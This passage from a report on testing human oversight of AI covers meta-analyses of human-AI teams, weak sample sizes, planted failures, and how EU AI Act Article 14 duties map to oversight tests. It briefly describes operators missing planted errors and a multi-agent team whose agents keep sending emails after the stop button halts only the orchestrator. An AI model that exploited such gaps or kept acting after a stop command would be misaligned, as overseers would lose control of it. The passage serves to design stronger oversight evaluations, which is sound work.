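Results also varied widely around the averages. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI combinations tended to lose performance in decision tasks and gain it in creating content, and they beat both partners where people alone were better than the AI. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But an update from October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), again found a loss against the better partner (g = −0.35, from 171 results) and a gain over people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955). The pattern is therefore not confined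 to the older kinds of AI that made up most of the 2024 analysis.

Neither comparison measures whether people understood the AI or could have redirected it. Someone who approves everything a good AI does will match its score, while someone who checks carefully may score slightly lower by rejecting a few correct answers. The careful checker is still the better overseer if the job is to catch one disastrous action in a thousand, even though catching it hardly changes the average score.

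People may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with human–AI combinations outperforming the better of the two alone when participants learned the outcomes of their decisions, and with combinations doing worse when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that feedback made the difference. But an experiment that never tells operators the outcomes may underestimate what they could learn from an explanation.

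### Small samples and rare failures

Many experiments on these interfaces had fewer than 40 participants, which is too few to detect moderate improvements. If a new display raises the share of errors that people catch from 50% to 70%, a tester needs about 93 independent judgements of wrong answers with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The final trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24.

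Serious failures are even harder to study because they are rare. If an agent went badly wrong in 1% of tasks, 28 operators who supervised 12 tasks each would see about three failures in total. Researchers usually plant failures, sometimes in half of the tasks. That provides more data, but people who see an error in every second task will probably check more carefully than people who have just approved fifty harmless requests. A more realistic test would hide one failure in a long stretch of routine work. Each person would then judge only one failure, so those 93 judgements would require 93 people for each display.

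The choice of participants also limits the results. Cody and colleagues recruited their 28 operators on and around a university campus. Most were between 18 and 30, and eleven were still completing an undergraduate degree. The operators had little training, so the study is a fair test of whether a newcomer can use the interface. An operator with a year's experience might understand the collectives better, or might have stopped paying attention to warnings. The simulated tasks add to the uncertainty because mistakes in a simulation don't hurt anyone.

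The order of conditions can make one look better than it is. This may have happened with the baseline model, which operators always used last. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people saw each question first without an explanation and then with one, so some of their extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question twice. Researchers could measure this effect by adding a comparison group that sees each question twice without an explanation.

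### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, this kind of evidence may become part of showing that a product is legal. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A team of agents that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that compares office suppliers probably would not.

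When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. December 2027 is therefore the likely date for most providers, who can confirm it in the current consolidated text of the Act.

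Article 14 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, in proportion to the risk, but it does not prescribe how to test this. The tests in this table would provide relevant evidence:

| What overseers must be able to do | Relevant test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies | Situation-awareness probes, and planted faults that operators have to find |
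| Remain aware that they may rely on the system too much | The share of planted wrong outputs that operators accept |
| Interpret its output correctly | Questions about what an output means, and predictions of how it would change with the input |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Steering trials in which the operator should reject or reverse the output |
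| Intervene in its operation, or stop it safely | The time from the stop command to a safe halt, and any actions completed in between |

Compliance also depends on the intended use and on the people the deploying organisation assigns to oversight, so passing these tests would not be enough to establish it. But a provider with only satisfaction ratings would have little evidence for any row.

The requirement about over-reliance is the easiest to satisfy formally, because a provider could put a warning in the manual and argue that overseers are now aware of the danger. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the instructions warned participants that the required checks covered only basic functions, but participants still left the defect unfixed in 43 of 71 tasks. Counting how many planted errors people accept gives much stronger evidence than showing that they were warned.

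The last requirement would be a problem for the drone interface if Article 14 applied to it, because operators cannot cancel the command to decide. A team of agents with a stop button may still fail the requirement if the button stops only the orchestrator while other agents finish sending emails. The tester should therefore press the button mid-task and time how long the last agent takes to stop.
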